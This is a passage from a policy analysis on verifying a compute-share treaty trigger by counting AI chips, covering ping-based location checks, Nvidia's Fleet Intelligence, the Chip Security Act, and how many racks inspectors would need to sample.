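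Counting older chips would depend on their owners registering them. The Chinese government might persuade Chinese companies to register smuggled chips, because owning them is legal in China. But the companies would want a promise that the United States wouldn't use the entries to punish their suppliers.

### Timing a chip's reply

A register goes out of date when someone moves a chip without recording the move. Ping-based location verification can check entries over the internet. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The signature shows which chip replied, and the owner can't prepare the reply in advance because the number is random.

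No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* between the chip and the server must satisfy

$$d \leq \frac{300\,t}{2} = 150\,t \text{ kilometres}$$

Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away and therefore not in Shenzhen. A smuggler can't get around this by placing a relay in Malaysia, because the number still has to travel to the chip and back. The owner can't speed up a reply, and delaying it only makes the chip look further away than it is.

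In practice the limit is larger than the chip's real distance, because light travels a third more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and producing the signature add time. A chip 500 kilometres away might take 10 milliseconds to answer, which proves only that it is within 1,500 kilometres. To locate a chip more precisely, the operator needs servers near it, preferably in several directions.

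Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond. This accuracy is too low to tell neighbouring data centres apart but is usually enough to identify the country. Exceptions that matter for a count of AI chips include Johor, which is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, and Shenzhen, which borders Hong Kong.

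### Chips that can't answer

The method can't locate a chip that is switched off, disconnected from the internet or unable to sign a message securely. Nvidia's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that the signed messages it relies on work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation.

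Nvidia's figures imply that its Blackwell chips made up about 45% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If Nvidia has supplied 60% of the compute added since then, nearly all of it Blackwell or newer, Blackwell and newer chips now make up about 54%. Almost half of the world's compute would therefore be out of reach, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, Huawei's Ascends and Nvidia's own Hoppers.

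It may be possible to locate some of the Hoppers. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary (Dorsey 2026), notes that developers have demonstrated timing-based location checks on H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged that a software-only version would be feasible and relatively cheap. But the owner has to install the software, and someone who bought a smuggled H100 has no reason to.

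On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no start date. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and open source. It monitors more than 100,000 chips, which would account for about 0.5% of the world's AI compute if they were all Blackwells.

A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, but it may also have failed or be in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. A missing response is therefore useful mainly as a reason to send an inspector.

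### CSET's comparison of methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET compared ways of checking a chip's location in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They considered inspections in person, by mail and by video; inventory software; and geolocation by satellite, network connections or response time. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and response-time checks met all four criteria. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. With video, for example, an owner could film the right servers and sell them the next day.

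The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario. In its summary, CSET recommends a response-time system with a small number of physical inspections.

That strongly supports using response-time checks to enforce export controls. But the ranking may not hold for a treaty trigger, because CSET compared how well the methods find diverted chips, while the trigger depends on total compute. An inspector checking one rack can notice 50 others that nobody declared, whereas a server only receives responses from chips already on its list. Inspectors can also examine Huawei's chips and old Nvidia ones. Location checks seem better suited to keeping a register current between inspections.

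*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an article on Tech Policy Press, argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A treaty that assigns chips to countries by location wouldn't need real-time tracking, since one reply per chip each quarter would be enough. The second objection is true, but it matters much less for such a treaty.

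### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers may soon require some kind of location check. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

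On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law, but it hadn't by 5 December.

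The committee's version would be less useful for counting compute under a treaty than its name suggests. It lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, so the department could pick periodic audits instead of response-time checks (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. It also applies only to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would omit the 72% of the world's compute that is in the United States.

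If the act passes this month and the department takes the full year, chips exported under the requirement would make up 62% of American chips abroad by the end of 2028, assuming 2.6-fold growth. The share would be smaller if export controls slowed sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the act, wants every exported chip tagged so that "we can tell what country it goes to". A treaty body would want this information, but the US government would own it.

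### How many racks inspectors have to check

Inspectors can check a declaration without opening every rack. Suppose a state declares 10,000 racks with equal compute. The inspectors choose *n* of them at random and check that each is in the declared place, has the right serial numbers and contains working chips. If 2% of the entries are false, the probability that the inspectors find none of them is about 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. To keep that below 5%, they need

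$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

The inspectors therefore have to check 149 racks. If all 149 match the declaration, the inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 2% of the entries are false. The table shows how many racks they have to check for other limits. The last column is for inspectors who decide in advance to accept one false entry, such as a clerical mistake.

| False entries to rule out | Racks to check, if none is false | Racks to check, if one is false |
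|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

The number of racks that inspectors would need to check hardly depends on how many are declared. They would need to check 138 racks if 1,000 were declared and 149 if a million were. If the racks differ in speed, the inspectors should choose each one with a probability proportional to its declared compute, so that the 2% is a share of compute rather than of racks.

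Travel is the main burden on inspectors. If the 10,000 racks were spread evenly over 50 sites, a random sample of 149 would take inspectors to about 47 of them. If each visit took four people five days, including travel, one round would take about 950 working days, or a year of full-time work for four to five people. Inspecting every rack at only three sites would take far fewer working days, but the state could put all its false entries at the 47 sites left out.

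The inspectors also have to check that the racks are real. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes owners passing audits with non-functional replica servers after sending the real chips elsewhere. Having a chip sign a random number and run a short calculation would expose a replica. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice so that owners can't move things before the inspectors arrive. During a count, a state might move the same racks from site to site ahead of the inspectors, but recording serial numbers would reveal this.

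If 2% of the declared chips never existed, removing them would lower both the members' count and the world total, so a combined share of 82% would fall by only 0.3 points. If those chips exist but are in a country outside the treaty, the share would fall by 1.6 points.

### Why a good sample can't rule out hidden sites

Suppose the same state has another 2,000 racks at sites it hasn't declared. The inspectors choose from the declared list, so they can't pick any of these. All 149 racks in the sample could be exactly as declared while the state's true total is 20% higher than declared. Even checking all 10,000 racks on the list wouldn't reveal the undeclared ones.

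The state might hide racks like these to keep the members below the threshold. Satellite images can reveal some hidden sites, mostly large ones. Sampling from the makers' records is a better check for small sites. The inspectors would choose 149 chips at random from all those the makers sold to customers in member states, again in proportion to compute, and ask to see each one. If all of them turned up at declared sites, the inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 2% of the compute sold was missing.

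This would work for chips sold openly to a member's companies. It would miss chips smuggled in, because the makers' records would list other buyers. It would also miss chips that a maker left out of its records. Inspectors would need access to both Huawei and SMIC to have much chance of finding hidden production in China.

### Counting chips in proposals for AI agreements

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require states to put every cluster above 16 H100e in declared facilities that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about as much power as a few electric cars charging at home, so satellites couldn't find an undeclared cluster of that size. It also provides for monitoring chip production, which would give inspectors a total to compare with the declarations. But these provisions would apply only once the agreement was in force.

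*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The first three mainly show what known chips are doing. Whistleblowers could also report a hidden site, so they would be more useful for a count. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. A trigger could avoid that problem, because counting requires much simpler tools than monitoring AI training.

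IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and what for. A trigger based on location needs only the location checks.

### Secrecy, security and who goes first

Companies will object that reporting sales by chip model and quarter would reveal their plans to competitors. Google, for example, has never published how many TPUs it owns. An auditor could collect the reports and publish only the world total, which would be enough for the subtraction.

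States could also keep most of their declarations secret. A state would publish a hash of its list of racks, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. Inspectors would then choose racks at random, and the state would reveal the entries for those racks. With a suitable kind of hash, it could prove that these entries were on the original list without revealing the others. The inspectors would still learn the location of each site they visited.

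Security is a harder objection to answer. A full list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets, and a chip that answers messages from a foreign server may worry its owner even if it does nothing else. IAPS suggests that regulators might eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted locations remotely. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, after American lawmakers called for tracking features. China would probably accept physical inspections of chips on its territory, with its officials present, more readily than messages from American servers.

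The inspections would also have to happen before the treaty binds anyone, so each government would be opening its data centres to a rival in return for a slowdown that might never start. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it, and with a compute-share trigger they would have to do some of that verification in advance.

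International law lets states agree to apply part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Sales reports are the easiest part to start with, because they require no foreign inspectors and only a few governments have to cooperate. The United States could order its own chipmakers to report their sales regardless of what China decided.

### The error range a willing group could reach

Suppose the United States and China both want an accurate count. Their chipmakers report sales, both governments declare their chips, and inspectors check 299 racks in each country. The treaty body then divides the two countries' declared compute by the chipmakers' world total. The table lists the main errors that would remain if the combined share is about 82%. The percentages are assumptions, except for the limit that comes from the rack sample.

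| Remaining error | Size | Effect on the share |
|---|---|---|
| World total | 2% | 1.6 points |
| Declared chips that are really elsewhere | 1% of declared compute | 0.8 points |
| Chips in the two countries that nobody declared | 2% of the world's compute | 2.0 points |
| Failed chips and differences in dates | 1% | 0.8 points |
| All four, if independent | | 2.8 points |

Undeclared chips are the largest source of error. At 2% of the world's compute, they would amount to about 1 million H100e, close to the estimated number of smuggled chips in China. They would always make the members' share look too low, so the body should add its best estimate of them and treat the 2 percentage points as the error in that correction.

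The body could also estimate the share by using customs records and export licences to count the chips outside the two countries. If better records reduced the error in that count from 30% to 20%, this second estimate would be accurate to about 3 percentage points. Averaging the two estimates would reduce the error to about 2 points if they were independent. Chips smuggled through Malaysia could distort both, so they wouldn't be entirely independent, and 2 to 3 points is a more cautious figure.

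Governments that started now could probably make the estimates precise enough in about a year, with the inspections taking longest. Chipmakers would have to keep reporting every quarter, because a country's share can change by about 2 percentage points in six months.

A group without China would gain less precision. If every other country joined, the members would hold about 90% of the world's compute, and a 35% error in the Chinese count would leave their share uncertain by about 3 percentage points. A register could show which American chips had gone missing, but Huawei wouldn't report its output. If the error in the Chinese count fell to 25%, the members' share would still be uncertain by more than 2 percentage points.

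If the United States and China reduced the error to 3 percentage points, an estimate that their combined share of global AI compute was 82% would mean an 86% chance that they had reached an 80% threshold, compared with 74% today. With an error of 2 points, the chance would be 95%.
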